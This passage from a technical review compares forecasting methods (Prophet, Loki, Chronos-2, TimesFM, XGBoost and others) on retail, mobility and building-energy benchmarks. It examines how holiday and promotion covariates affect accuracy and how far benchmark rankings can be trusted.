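| TaxiBJ, half-hourly taxi traffic in Beijing | 1,024 areas | 7 days | 1 day | 20 |
| M5, daily Walmart sales | 70 store departments | 364 days | 28 days | 1 |
| Rossmann, daily drugstore sales | 1,115 shops | 364 days | 28 days | 162 |
| Seoul Bike, hourly bike rentals | 1 | 7 days | 1 day | 73 |

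Models that accept known-future covariates received the same events and other conditions but encoded them differently. These included prices and promotions for M5, and promotions, holidays and opening days for Rossmann. PatchTST received only past values of the series.

The main measure is the standardised MAE, which divides each absolute error by the standard deviation of the training data. The results for seven of the models were as follows, with AutoARIMA-X standing for an automatically selected ARIMA model with covariates:

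| Standardised MAE | Ride-Hailing | TaxiBJ | M5 | Rossmann | Seoul Bike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.2602 | 0.2040 | 0.1083 | 0.1920 | 0.7736 |
| NeuralProphet | 0.1882 | 0.1323 | 0.1032 | 0.2045 | 1.2371 |
| AutoARIMA-X | 0.4607 | 0.1718 | 0.1179 | 0.1927 | 0.5843 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.1692 | 0.1191 | 0.1067 | 0.1591 | 0.3310 |
| TiDE | 0.1625 | 0.1333 | 0.1080 | 0.1597 | 0.6079 |
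| PatchTST | 0.1618 | 0.1323 | 0.1022 | 0.2482 | 0.5343 |
| Loki | 0.1570 | 0.1128 | 0.0958 | 0.1365 | 0.3238 |

Loki had the lowest error on every dataset. Its error was 12 to 58 percent below Prophet's and 2.2 to 11.7 percent below the next-best model's. Prophet ranked ninth of 19 on Rossmann, 15th on M5, last on TaxiBJ and second to last on the other two datasets.

Information about future events clearly helped on Rossmann. All eight models without it had errors of at least 0.248, while all eleven models with it had errors below 0.205, whether or not they were neural. On M5, however, PatchTST beat every model in the table except Loki without using any price or holiday data. That test covers only one 28-day period of department-level sales, so events may have had little effect in that period.

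Prophet beat NeuralProphet on Rossmann and Seoul Bike. NeuralProphet's yearly cycle may explain the Seoul Bike result. Zhu and colleagues switched it on with only 255 days of training data, although the program requires two years by default, so the cycle had no data for the rest of the year. The test period was also unusual because the bike service was closed for almost 13 percent of the hours, compared with less than 1 percent in training.

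### Where Loki's advantage comes from

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of Loki in turn and retrained it. Four of the results on the two retail datasets and TaxiBJ are especially informative:

| Standardised MAE | Rossmann | M5 | TaxiBJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network without event responses | 0.1871 | 0.1035 | 0.1228 |
| Events as ordinary inputs | 0.1817 | 0.1026 | 0.1227 |
| Response added to the forecast only | 0.1476 | 0.0985 | 0.1802 |
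| Full Loki | 0.1365 | 0.0958 | 0.1128 |

On Rossmann, most of the gain came from adjusting the forecast for future events. Also removing the effects of past events from the history reduced the error by a further 8 percent. On TaxiBJ, adjusting only the forecast made it much worse. There, the network's input history was distorted by the holiday, and Loki then applied the holiday effect on top of the network's forecast.

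The error of Loki's main network on Rossmann was a third higher than full Loki's when the network took events as ordinary inputs. TiDE and the Temporal Fusion Transformer also take events as ordinary inputs, but their errors were only about 0.16, so the version of Loki with ordinary inputs was evidently a poor example of that approach. Its result therefore doesn't show that networks should always model events separately. Full Loki beat DAG, the best network with ordinary inputs on Rossmann, by 12 percent, which is a fairer estimate of Loki's advantage over that approach.

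Multiplying event effects affected Loki's accuracy more than the paper's main idea, which is to use one response function for both the past and the future. A version with two separate functions had an error of 0.1396 on Rossmann and was slightly more accurate than the shared-function version on Seoul Bike. A version that added and subtracted event effects had an error of 0.1590 on Rossmann, 16 percent above the full model. Prophet's effects are additive by default, which may have made it less accurate on the same data.

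Zhu and colleagues inserted artificial events of known size into real series to test whether Loki learned the right event effects, which a lower forecast error does not prove. On Ride-Hailing, Loki's error in estimating the size of future effects was 0.023, compared with 0.328 when assuming no event effect. When the artificial events added a fixed amount instead of a percentage, Loki's error was 0.100 and the additive version's was 0.025. Loki also recovered effects less accurately when their size depended on the series' recent values. This could easily happen in a shop, for instance if a promotion has a smaller effect when demand is already high.

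The analysis by type of period uses Ride-Hailing alone. Zhu and colleagues sorted the test windows by whether an event was active in the input, in the horizon or in both, and compared Loki with its main network alone:

| Event in the input | Event in the horizon | Windows | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4,492 | 1.75% |
| Yes | No | 15,793 | 2.38% |
| No | Yes | 1,269 | 3.39% |
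| Yes | Yes | 14,046 | 6.25% |

The gains are larger when there are more events, as they should be if Loki works as intended. However, the events on Ride-Hailing include spells of bad weather, and the models received the actual weather in advance. A window with an event is therefore often just one with bad weather that was already in the model's input.

The third row contains the clearest evidence about holidays. In 1,127 of its 1,269 windows, a traditional festival was the only type of event in the horizon. In four of five training runs, Loki did slightly worse on these windows than the version that left the history unadjusted. This is not surprising, because removing past events can help little when none is active in the input. Loki's gain before a festival therefore came from the forecast step alone.

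### How much history Prophet received

Prophet did not learn from the same records as the neural networks, although the heading of the results table might suggest it did. Zhu and colleagues refitted Prophet at every forecast origin, using only the input window. The networks received the same window as input, but their weights were trained on the whole training period. The M5 records cover more than five years, and Prophet learned from only the last 364 days of them.

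Prophet had only seven days of data on TaxiBJ and Seoul Bike. It had to estimate a weekly cycle from one example of each weekday, and it had no coefficient for any type of event that did not occur that week, so it forecast a holiday as an ordinary day if the previous week had no holidays. Its poor results on these two datasets are therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform with its usual amount of data.

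On the two retail datasets, the window contained at most one occurrence of each annual holiday. It was also too short for Prophet's yearly cycle, which by default requires two years of data. The Rossmann records start in January 2013 and the test starts in early 2015, so more than two years of data were available at every test origin. Since Prophet was refitted each time, giving it the full record would not have required more fits.

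Another model in the comparison gives some idea of what a longer history might have done. It is a regression for the logarithm of sales, in the style of SCAN\*PRO, a marketing model from the 1980s. Like Prophet, it is a local model with seasonal waves and one coefficient per covariate, but Zhu and colleagues fitted it to each series' training data:

| Standardised MAE | Ride-Hailing | TaxiBJ | M5 | Rossmann | Seoul Bike |
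|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear regression | 0.2098 | 0.1214 | 0.1450 | 0.1779 | 0.3585 |
| Prophet | 0.2602 | 0.2040 | 0.1083 | 0.1920 | 0.7736 |

The regression beat Prophet on four of the five datasets but did much worse on M5. On TaxiBJ it came third of 19 models, behind Loki and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, and on Seoul Bike its error was less than half of Prophet's. Besides the difference in history, the regression differs from Prophet in that it multiplies its effects, includes a yearly cycle and adjusts its level to recent errors. Its results still show that a simple model fitted to one series at a time can compete with neural networks when it has enough data.

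Comparing with the regression also gives a more cautious estimate of what neural networks add on Rossmann. TiDE, DAG and the Temporal Fusion Transformer had 17 to 19 percent less error than Prophet, but only 10 to 13 percent less than the regression. Loki had 29 percent less error than Prophet and 23 percent less than the regression. Nobody tested a well-configured Prophet with the full history, so the neural networks' advantage over it is unknown.

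AutoARIMA-X, which also used the whole training period and a yearly cycle, matched Prophet's accuracy on Rossmann. On Ride-Hailing its mean squared error was 29.4, compared with 0.6 for Prophet, so a small number of its forecasts must have been very far off. A person checking them would probably have caught these errors, but an automatic benchmark includes them in the average.

### How far to trust the ranking

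The forecasts for three of the five datasets (TaxiBJ, Seoul Bike and Ride-Hailing) use weather observed during the forecast period. The retail datasets contain no weather data, so their results are closer to what a manager could achieve, provided the event schedules were final when the forecasts were issued.

Some of the neural networks may also have performed below their potential. Zhu and colleagues list one patch length for PatchTST, 48 steps, which is a day of half-hourly data but almost seven weeks of daily data. For the retail datasets, they adapted the patch length of another network, TimeXer, to seven days. PatchTST might have done better there with shorter patches, although it still wouldn't have had Rossmann's promotions as an input. They also had to write their own versions of SPADE and CEDAR, a network that corrects a base forecast for events, because neither has public code.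 CEDAR came closest to Loki on Rossmann, but the use of a reimplementation matters little there because DAG, which they ran from its official code, did almost as well as CEDAR.

Diebold–Mariano tests support Loki's lead over the best competing model on Rossmann ($p<0.001$) and Ride-Hailing ($p=0.01$), but not on TaxiBJ ($p=0.20$) or Seoul Bike ($p=0.85$). On Seoul Bike, the Temporal Fusion Transformer also had a lower mean squared error than Loki. M5 has only one test origin, which is too few for the test. None of these tests compares Loki with Prophet.

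Even on Rossmann, the 162 daily origins with 28-day horizons cover only 189 days, or fewer than seven non-overlapping forecast periods. The records end on 31 July 2015, so the test starts in late January and includes Easter but not Christmas. Since promotions are much more common than public holidays in these data, Loki's lead on Rossmann is mainly evidence about promotions, closures and ordinary days.

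Errors on the day after an event give some information about carry-over. On Rossmann, they were 0.132 for Loki, 0.137 for DAG, 0.182 for PatchTST and 0.211 for Prophet. PatchTST beat Prophet on these days despite having no information about events, although Prophet was well ahead of it over all days. Prophet's overall advantage seems to come from the event days themselves.

On Rossmann, Zhu and colleagues also counted how often each model wrongly extended the effect of a past event. Prophet did so in 23.5 percent of the cases they examined, more than any other model, compared with 8.0 percent for Loki and 7.2 percent for PatchTST. The measure counts any sufficiently large error in the direction of the past event, so a less accurate model will make more such errors by chance. This may explain Prophet's high rate, which is otherwise odd because the model has no term for recent sales.

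Loki also depends heavily on correct dates. When Zhu and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the events from the Rossmann schedule without retraining, Loki's error rose by 22 percent. When they moved promotions and school holidays by two days and public holidays by one, its error doubled to about 0.28, which is worse than PatchTST's 0.248 without any schedule. They did not repeat the experiment with Prophet, but its error would presumably rise too, since it applies its coefficients on whatever dates it receives. On M5, moving every event by one day raised Loki's error by 14 percent. Wrong dates do the most harm to models that make good use of accurate ones, which is a further reason to test with the promotion plans as they stood at the forecast origin.

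## Pretrained models on benchmarks with covariates

Developers offer pretrained models for time series of every kind, so five datasets are too few to test them. Shchur and colleagues built *fev-bench* to test them on a wider range of data. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets: 26 on energy, 20 each on retail and cloud computing, 10 on economics, 8 on health, 7 on mobility and 5 on nature. Forty-six of the tasks include covariates. Shchur and colleagues list eight other general benchmarks, none of which has tasks with covariates.

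Thirty of the *fev-bench* tasks have known-future covariates. Half of these are retail tasks, with columns such as prices, promotions and holidays. The other half forecast electricity load, electricity prices, solar output or air quality, mainly from weather or the grid operator's own forecasts. An average gain from covariates on this benchmark therefore reflects the value of weather and power-grid data as much as the value of holiday data.

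Shchur and colleagues tested 21 models on *fev-bench*. Nine are pretrained, and three are networks trained separately for each task (DeepAR, PatchTST and the Temporal Fusion Transformer). The rest are two boosted-tree packages, four statistical methods and three simple rules, including the seasonal naive forecast. They did not test Prophet, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about it, through the statistical methods and the trees.

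The statistical entry with the highest win rate is an ensemble of univariate methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Like Prophet, it fits one series at a time, but it has no holiday table, so it is not a close substitute for Prophet. On the Rossmann sales data, Prophet beat every model that lacked the schedule of future events, so on similar data a pretrained model's lead over the ensemble could be much larger than its lead over Prophet.

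### Skill on quantile and point forecasts

The table gives skill scores for eight of the models. A skill score is the average reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast. CatBoost is a package for boosted trees, and TiRex is a pretrained recurrent network.

| Model | Quantile forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% |
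| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 29.8% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| CatBoost | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |

Chronos-2 has the lowest error on both quantile and point forecasts. Its quantile error is 22 percent below the Temporal Fusion Transformer's and 34 percent below the statistical ensemble's. Its point forecast error is 15 percent below CatBoost's and 23 percent below the ensemble's.

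The Temporal Fusion Transformer is nine points ahead of CatBoost on quantile forecasts but three points behind on point forecasts. This is probably because the network learns quantiles directly during training, while boosted trees usually learn a single number and get their quantiles from a later adjustment. A study that reported only one of these measures could give a misleading comparison of networks and trees.

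An average can also hide tasks on which the leading model does badly. Ansari and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model with the best one on each task. Chronos-2's point forecasts fell short of the best by 4.5 percent on average, and those of the next model, TimesFM-2.5, by 10.5 percent.

The gap to the statistical methods calls for caution, partly because Shchur and Ansari led the work on both *fev-bench* and Chronos-2. They also limited the statistical methods to seasonal cycles of at most 200 steps to save time. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the daily cycle exceeded the limit on 13 tasks. In four other runs, the ensemble took more than six hours and was given the seasonal naive score. *Foundation or Formula* notes a wider complaint that evaluations of pretrained models use poorly tuned classical baselines. However, the cycle limit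 does not affect daily or weekly retail data, and Chronos-2's lead is too large for four failed runs to explain.

The choice of tasks has little effect on the leader, Chronos-2, but it changes the order of the baselines. When each of the seven domains has equal weight, Chronos-2 has a quantile skill of 45.3 percent, and the statistical ensemble overtakes CatBoost, with 21.5 percent against 20.6 percent.

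The *FETS Benchmark* (2026) compares Chronos-2 with stronger tree models on energy data. The tree models were tuned and trained on the full history of each series, using a selection of the most useful covariates. Chronos-2 received only limited history and unfiltered covariates. It still had the lowest median error over 17,010 experiments, and tuned trees were ahead on only one of the other measures.

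### Standings in September 2026

Newer models have since joined the leaderboard. In their report of 22 September 2026, Meyer and colleagues, the developers of t0, list these quantile skill scores:

| Model | All 100 tasks | 42 tasks with past or future covariates |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| t0-beta | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| Toto 2.0 (1 billion weights) | 44.4% | 38.9% |
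| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 43.3% |

TimesFM-3 has about 3 percent less error than Chronos-2, a small gap compared with the one between either model and the statistical methods. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts series into eight groups by their structure, and TimesFM-3 also came first in at least five of them on every collection of tasks, including a 20-task version of *fev-bench*.

Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, is ahead of TabPFN-TS-3 across all tasks combined but more than four points behind it on the tasks with covariates. The first version of Toto ignored covariates, and the second presumably does too. The right-hand column is therefore more useful for a shop with a promotion plan.

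A model can do well on these benchmarks without special training on time series. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published eight days before the t0 report, describes a general model for tables. Prior Labs ran it on *fev-bench* with the same method as TabPFN-TS. It placed sixth, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. It scored 1.1 points above TabPFN-TS-3, which was trained specifically on time series.

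### The same model with and without covariates

A covariate ablation measures how much covariates help by running the same model with and without them, whereas a comparison between models also reflects their other differences. Shchur and colleagues ran this ablation on Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, using the 42 tasks with covariates that vary over time. Meyer and colleagues ran it on t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models.

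| Model | Tasks | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha | 30 with known-future covariates | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha | 12 with past-only covariates | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |

TabPFN-TS gained the most, although it cannot use past-only covariates. Its whole gain must therefore come from the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, which works out to about 17 percent less error on those tasks. This agrees with *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026), in which TabPFN-TS used covariates better than Chronos-2 on simple artificial series, especially at short horizons. The study suggests that this is because TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial regression problems.

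Using covariates moved TabPFN-TS from behind TimesFM-2.5 to five points ahead of it. TimesFM-2.5 ignores covariates and has a skill of 37.4 percent on these tasks. By contrast, forecasting several related targets together instead of one at a time added only 0.6 points to Chronos-2's skill on the 35 tasks that allow it.

Two tasks account for about 40 percent of t0-alpha's total gain on the 30 tasks with known-future covariates. On German day-ahead electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of load and of solar and wind generation cut the model's error by 51 percent. On daily Rossmann sales, the planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43 percent. Over the other 28 tasks, the average reduction in error is about 6.5 percent.

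On 11 of the 30 tasks, t0-alpha did worse with the covariates than without them. The largest increase in error was 15 percent, on a 15-minute electricity series with weather covariates. On the weekly and monthly M5 tasks, adding eight columns of prices, calendar events and food-assistance days changed the error by less than 2 percent in either direction. This may be partly because one holiday has little effect on a monthly total. t0-alpha's pretraining data also include M5, so it may already have learned much of what the columns could add. But PatchTST did well without any prices or events in Zhu and colleagues' daily M5 test, which also suggests that these covariates add little on M5.

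### How extra information can make a forecast worse

Useless covariates can make a pretrained model's forecasts worse, because the model has to infer from the history it is given which covariates matter, and it can treat a coincidence as a real relationship. The weekly sales task from Rohlik, an online grocer, has 13 known-future covariates and a median of 150 weeks of history. With so many covariates and so few weeks, some are likely to correlate with sales by chance. Training t0-alpha with decoy covariates evidently did not fully prevent it from treating such correlations as real.

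Useful covariates can also make forecasts worse if they are poorly encoded. Kreusel and colleagues found that one-hot calendar columns slightly improved Chronos-2's holiday forecasts but raised its error on all other days by 4 percent. Because ordinary days are far more common, the overall error rose by 3 percent. Target encoding reduced the error on both kinds of day. The researchers suggest that many calendar columns dilute what the model can learn from the series itself.

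The best encoding differed between models. TabPFN-TS-3 improved with all seven encodings that Kreusel and colleagues tried, but TiRex-2 improved overall only with the three that compress the calendar into a single column. TabPFN-TS-3 had the lowest error on holidays with one-hot columns, and TimesFM-3 had the lowest with the encoding that treats each holiday as a Sunday.

This weakens benchmark rankings as evidence about holidays. *fev-bench* stores some categories as text and others as numbers or true-or-false values, and the software connecting each model to the benchmark determines how they are converted. A low score can therefore reflect the conversion as well as the model. Kreusel and colleagues also point out that the t0 results cannot show whether the 11 failures came from useless covariates or from a poor encoding of useful ones.

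Accuracy also depends on the timing of the covariates. Meyer and colleagues shifted the load and generation forecasts in the German price task by up to 64 hours. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled t0-alpha's error, about the same increase as from removing the columns altogether. Moving the Rossmann events by a day or two had a similar effect on Loki.

Finally, the future may contain covariate values that the history does not. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) calls this covariate novelty. A future price is novel if it is below the lowest or above the highest past price of that series, and a category is novel if it has never occurred before. If the shop has always charged between £8 and £10 for an item, a price of £6 is novel, and so is the first two-for-one offer.

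Pan and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 88,476 series of simulated tumour growth, German river flow and intensive-care records. In 52 of 54 comparisons, a model's error was higher on series with novel values than on series with familiar ones. The increase was largest for simulated patients who started treatment after a history without any, for whom errors were 24 to 57 times as high. On the river data, errors grew as the new values moved further outside the past range.

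None of these series are sales. Pan and colleagues did not run the models without covariates, so it is unclear whether the covariates caused the higher errors. New conditions are harder to forecast with any method. Prophet, for example, would extend its straight line to the £6 price, which may be wrong, and would forecast no effect from the first two-for-one offer.

### RideBench and its holiday scores

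*fev-bench* has no separate scores for holidays. *RideBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports them for half-hourly data on 200 areas from the ride-hailing company DiDi. Zhu and colleagues also used this data. Lin and colleagues trained most of their models on the first three years, tuned them on the next six months and tested them on the last six. Each model received four weeks of history and forecast one week ahead. The table gives the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) for six of the 32 methods. CrossLinear is a network that takes covariates.

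| WAPE | All periods | Bad weather | Holidays | Large events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiDE | 10.43% | 12.93% | 12.82% | 11.04% |
| CrossLinear | 10.51% | 12.69% | 13.28% | 11.00% |
| PatchTST | 10.79% | 13.91% | 15.07% | 11.30% |
| Chronos-2 | 10.89% | 13.63% | 15.23% | 11.55% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 11.60% | 14.48% | 15.85% | 12.08% |
| Seasonal naive | 14.90% | 17.55% | 19.81% | 14.22% |

TiDE's error was 4 percent lower than Chronos-2's over all periods but 16 percent lower on holidays. Although Chronos-2 received the holiday columns, it did slightly worse on holidays than PatchTST, which did not receive them.

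Lin and colleagues found that covariates helped Chronos-2 less on holidays than in bad weather. They suggest that a pretrained model may not correctly interpret the codes for different holidays. Another plausible cause is the short history Chronos-2 was given. TiDE learned the effect of each holiday from three years of training data, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from the four weeks before the forecast, which seldom contain the same holiday but are much more likely to contain bad weather. Giving Chronos-2 more history would not fully solve this, because its limit of 8,192 steps covers only about 170 days of half-hourly data. For a shop forecasting daily sales, the same limit would cover several past Christmases.

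The amount of training data also affects whether a trained network is worth the effort. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 200 areas and tested them all on the same ten. Chronos-2 did well against networks trained on only ten areas, but the networks kept improving as they trained on more. A chain with hundreds of shops may therefore gain more from training its own network than a chain with ten would.

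At an eight-week horizon, the networks with covariates lost their advantage. ModernTCN, a network without future covariates, had the lowest WAPE at 12.62 percent, compared with 13.28 for TiDE and 13.74 for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 had the lowest WAPE of all 32 methods in the first of the eight weeks, so its forecasts worsened faster than those of ModernTCN and TiDE. The shop's four-week horizon lies between the two that Lin and colleagues tested.

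The six-month test period contains few distinct holidays, so the holiday scores could change with another period, even though they average over 200 areas. Lin and colleagues also tuned only the learning rate. DiDi altered the data to protect its business information.

*RideBench* does not include Prophet either. Zhu and colleagues tested Prophet on the DiDi data, and its error was 60 percent higher than TiDE's. However, Prophet had only four weeks of history, as did Chronos-2 in *RideBench*.

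## Errors on holidays and ordinary days in a university building

Vasulkar and colleagues forecast the hourly electricity use of a teaching building on the Delft campus of The Hague University of Applied Sciences, giving Prophet a full year of history rather than four weeks. Their test covers one building, but it compares Prophet, boosted trees, a locally trained neural network and a pretrained model on the same days, and it scores holidays separately.

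### A year of history and 57 test days

The records run from September 2022 to 30 March 2024. The building used 176 kWh an hour on an average workday, 92 at weekends and 88 on holidays, and most of the difference was in the daytime. The holiday label marks the university's own breaks and closures, so it covers 115 of the 573 days. This gives a model far more examples of holidays to learn from than the shop manager's data gives of Christmas.

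Vasulkar and colleagues kept 30 of 47 candidate covariates: 21 calendar and schedule columns, seven weather columns, and electricity use 24 and 168 hours earlier. They dropped 14 weather columns that had no consistent counterpart in all three of their weather sources, and the three columns that failed the audit of forecast-time inputs.

They chose each model's settings on 90 days of data, from early November 2023 to early February 2024, and tested the models on the next 57 days. Every day they refitted Prophet, XGBoost and an LSTM on the latest 365 days and forecast the next 24 hours. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps a running state, as DeepAR does, but this one is a local model, trained only on this building's data. TimesFM kept its pretrained weights and took the latest records as input. Both versions of TimesFM 3.0 scored best in validation with a full year of input.

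Vasulkar and colleagues tuned their models more evenly than most comparisons with Prophet do. They tried 96 settings for XGBoost, 96 for each of two Prophet versions, 72 for the LSTM and 64 for each version of TimesFM 3.0, and tested every setting on all 90 validation days. They turned off Prophet's yearly cycle because each fit used only one year of data.

The models' inputs were less evenly matched. The LSTM received only the past week's electricity use. One version of Prophet used only its trend, cycles and holiday term, and the other added the remaining 29 covariates as regressors. These include the two lags, which give Prophet a link to recent values that its standard form lacks.

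Direct leakage into TimesFM is unlikely because the university had not yet published the building's records. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* model card also gives cutoffs of November 2023 for the Wikimedia page views and the end of 2022 for the Google search data used in pretraining. Both cutoffs are before the test days.

### Overall errors and the intervals around them

The errors below are in kWh per hour. The last column gives each model's average daily MAE minus XGBoost's, with a 95 percent interval from the paired bootstrap. A negative value means the listed model had a lower error than XGBoost.

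| Model | MAE | RMSE | Difference from XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 with covariates | 19.97 | 30.26 | −2.48 (−5.14 to 0.13) |
| TimesFM 3.0 without covariates | 20.01 | 32.45 | −2.44 (−5.83 to 1.34) |
| XGBoost | 22.45 | 31.11 | – |
| Prophet with regressors | 24.91 | 34.22 | 2.46 (0.42 to 4.62) |
| LSTM with linear correction | 30.07 | 43.53 | 7.62 (3.43 to 11.90) |
| Prophet without regressors | 30.22 | 38.19 | 7.76 (4.26 to 10.96) |
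| LSTM | 30.84 | 46.22 | 8.39 (3.53 to 13.46) |
| Weekly seasonal naive | 35.27 | 53.26 | 12.82 (8.42 to 17.74) |

TimesFM with covariates had 43 percent less error than the weekly seasonal naive forecast and 20 percent less than the better Prophet model. Its lead over XGBoost could be due to chance, since the interval for the difference contains zero.

XGBoost's lead over Prophet with regressors is also less secure than the interval suggests. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, but Vasulkar and colleagues made ten comparisons with XGBoost, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 2.8. They give no interval for the difference between Prophet and TimesFM, although it is twice as large.

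The locally trained LSTM did worse than Prophet with regressors, even after a linear regression on all 30 covariates had corrected its errors. Nobody tested the LSTM with the calendar as an ordinary input, so these results don't show how well it would do that way. TimesFM without covariates also used only past electricity use, but its error was a third lower than the LSTM's. It had a year of input rather than a week and had been pretrained on a huge number of other series. TimesFM also beat Prophet, so whether a neural network outperforms Prophet on this building depends on which network is tested.

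The validation scores are a further reason not to read much into the order of the top three models. In validation, TimesFM without covariates had the lowest RMSE (28.64), followed by XGBoost (28.76) and TimesFM with covariates (28.90). The order was reversed on the test days, so an operator who chose by validation score would have picked the model with the highest test RMSE of the three.

The same thing happened, more strongly, with the older TimesFM 2.5, which needs a separate regression to use covariates. Running the regression first and using TimesFM to forecast the remainder lowered the validation RMSE from 36.3 to 31.7 but raised the MAE on the test days from 21.07 to 25.14. Using the regression afterwards to correct TimesFM's errors gave a test MAE of 20.88, only slightly better than TimesFM 2.5 alone.

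### Time to fit and time to forecast

| Model | Median time to fit | Median time to forecast 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.84 s | 0.001 s |
| Prophet without regressors | 2.09 s | 0.30 s |
| Prophet with regressors | 4.19 s | 0.32 s |
| LSTM | 99.05 s | 0.15 s |
| TimesFM 3.0 without covariates | none | 0.40 s |
| TimesFM 3.0 with covariates | none | 0.92 s |

These running times matter little for one building and one forecast a day, but they matter more for tuning, because every trial involved 90 daily fits. If those fits took as long as the ones in the test and ran one after another, tuning would take about two hours for XGBoost, ten hours for Prophet with regressors and more than seven days for the LSTM. The times are not strictly comparable, since the models ran on different hardware, and they exclude the pretraining of TimesFM.

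A building operator may not be able to use the most accurate model, TimesFM 3.0, because Google Research released its weights under a non-commercial licence. Vasulkar and colleagues note that this licence excludes production use. Jain and Sen announced that the model would also come to BigQuery, Google's commercial data service.

### How a holiday gain disappears in the average

Adding 30 covariates to TimesFM lowered its overall MAE by 0.04 kWh, with an interval from −2.74 to 2.09 for the change. It would be easy to conclude that the covariates did nothing. But the errors by type of day tell a different story (the weekend figures follow from the others):

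| Days | Number | MAE without covariates | MAE with covariates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workdays | 34 | 16.65 | 18.85 | +2.20 |
| Weekend days | 12 | 16.3 | 18.8 | +2.4 |
| Holidays | 11 | 34.40 | 24.76 | −9.64 |
| All days | 57 | 20.01 | 19.97 | −0.04 |

On the 11 holidays, the covariates cut the error by 28 percent, or 9.64 kWh on average. On the other 46 days, they raised it by about 2.26 kWh on average. These increases total about 104 kWh (46 × 2.26), which nearly cancels the total holiday reduction of about 106 kWh (11 × 9.64).

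The overall result therefore depends on how many holidays the test happens to contain. If a share $p$ of the days are holidays and the errors on each type of day stay the same, adding the covariates changes the MAE by

$$\Delta(p) = 2.26\,(1-p) - 9.64\,p.$$

The covariates leave the MAE unchanged when 19 percent of the days are holidays, and in the test 11 of 57 days were, or 19.3 percent. Over the building's full record the share is 20 percent, and the covariates would lower the MAE by about 0.1 kWh. In a building with the same errors but only ten holidays in 365 days, the covariates would raise the MAE by about 1.9 kWh, or 11 percent, although they would still remove more than a quarter of the error on every holiday.

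An operator could try to keep the gain on holidays and avoid the loss on ordinary days by using the covariates only for calendar holidays. On these 57 days, that rule would have given an MAE of about 18.2, roughly 9 percent lower than either version of TimesFM. I offer it only as a suggestion, because it comes from looking at the test results and needs a test on other days.

The covariates probably helped on holidays by indicating when a break would start. Without them, nothing in TimesFM's input shows that a break starts tomorrow, so the model presumably forecasts another working day. Once the break has begun, the input includes the previous day's low use and the forecast can adjust. The errors fit this explanation. Without covariates, the RMSE on holidays was 53.74, far above the MAE of 34.40, which means that a few hours had very large errors. With covariates, the RMSE fell to 39.47.

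The loss on ordinary days is harder to explain. Many of the columns repeat information. The hour of the day, for instance, appears as a number, a sine and a cosine, and the two lags repeat values that TimesFM already has in its history. Having so many columns may dilute what TimesFM learns from the series itself. Kreusel and colleagues suspected the same of calendar columns in Chronos-2. A run with only the holiday and opening-hours columns would help settle this, but Vasulkar and colleagues tested the covariates only as a complete set.

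Eleven holidays are also a small sample. Easter Sunday 2024 fell on 31 March, the day after the test ended, so most of the 11 days must belong to the university's own breaks. Several were probably consecutive, and errors within one break are likely to be similar. In the validation period, which includes Christmas, TimesFM had a slightly lower MAE without covariates (19.37) than with them (19.98). The direction of the holiday effect is plausible, but its size could easily differ in another year.

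### Prophet on workdays and closed days

Prophet gained from its regressors on both kinds of day. The table combines weekends and holidays as non-workdays.

| Model | Workday MAE | Non-workday MAE | Non-workday RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 with covariates | 18.85 | 21.63 | 35.63 |
| XGBoost | 22.88 | 21.81 | 29.50 |
| Prophet with regressors | 23.18 | 27.47 | 37.80 |
| Prophet without regressors | 25.88 | 36.62 | 45.87 |
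| Weekly seasonal naive | 32.29 | 39.68 | 60.67 |

On workdays, Prophet with regressors had almost the same error as XGBoost, but on non-workdays its error was 26 percent higher. Without regressors, Prophet was only slightly better on non-workdays than repeating last week's values.

Even the plain version received the holidays, so the form of the holiday term is probably part of the reason for that last result. With hourly data, Prophet applies one coefficient to the whole day, so an additive holiday effect lowers the forecast by the same amount at three in the morning as at noon, but the building's closures lower its consumption mainly in the daytime. The column for opening hours can correct this, because it raises the forecast only when the building is open. The shop manager would not have this problem with daily totals.

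XGBoost can learn the combination of holiday and hour, and it made the fewest large errors on non-workdays. Its MAE on those days was almost the same as that of TimesFM with covariates, but its RMSE was 17 percent lower. An operator who is mainly concerned about large errors during closures would have good reason to prefer it.

### The earlier study of the same building

Some of the same researchers had already compared forecasters on this building in a study led by Stienstra, also published in 2026. Vasulkar and colleagues summarise its results, which cover 51 workdays. Prophet had the lowest MAE, at 17.78 kWh, compared with 22.53 for XGBoost and 29.21 for an LSTM, but XGBoost had the lowest percentage error and mean squared error.

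These results are compatible because the measures weight errors differently. Prophet probably made a few larger errors, and XGBoost was probably more accurate at night, when consumption is low.

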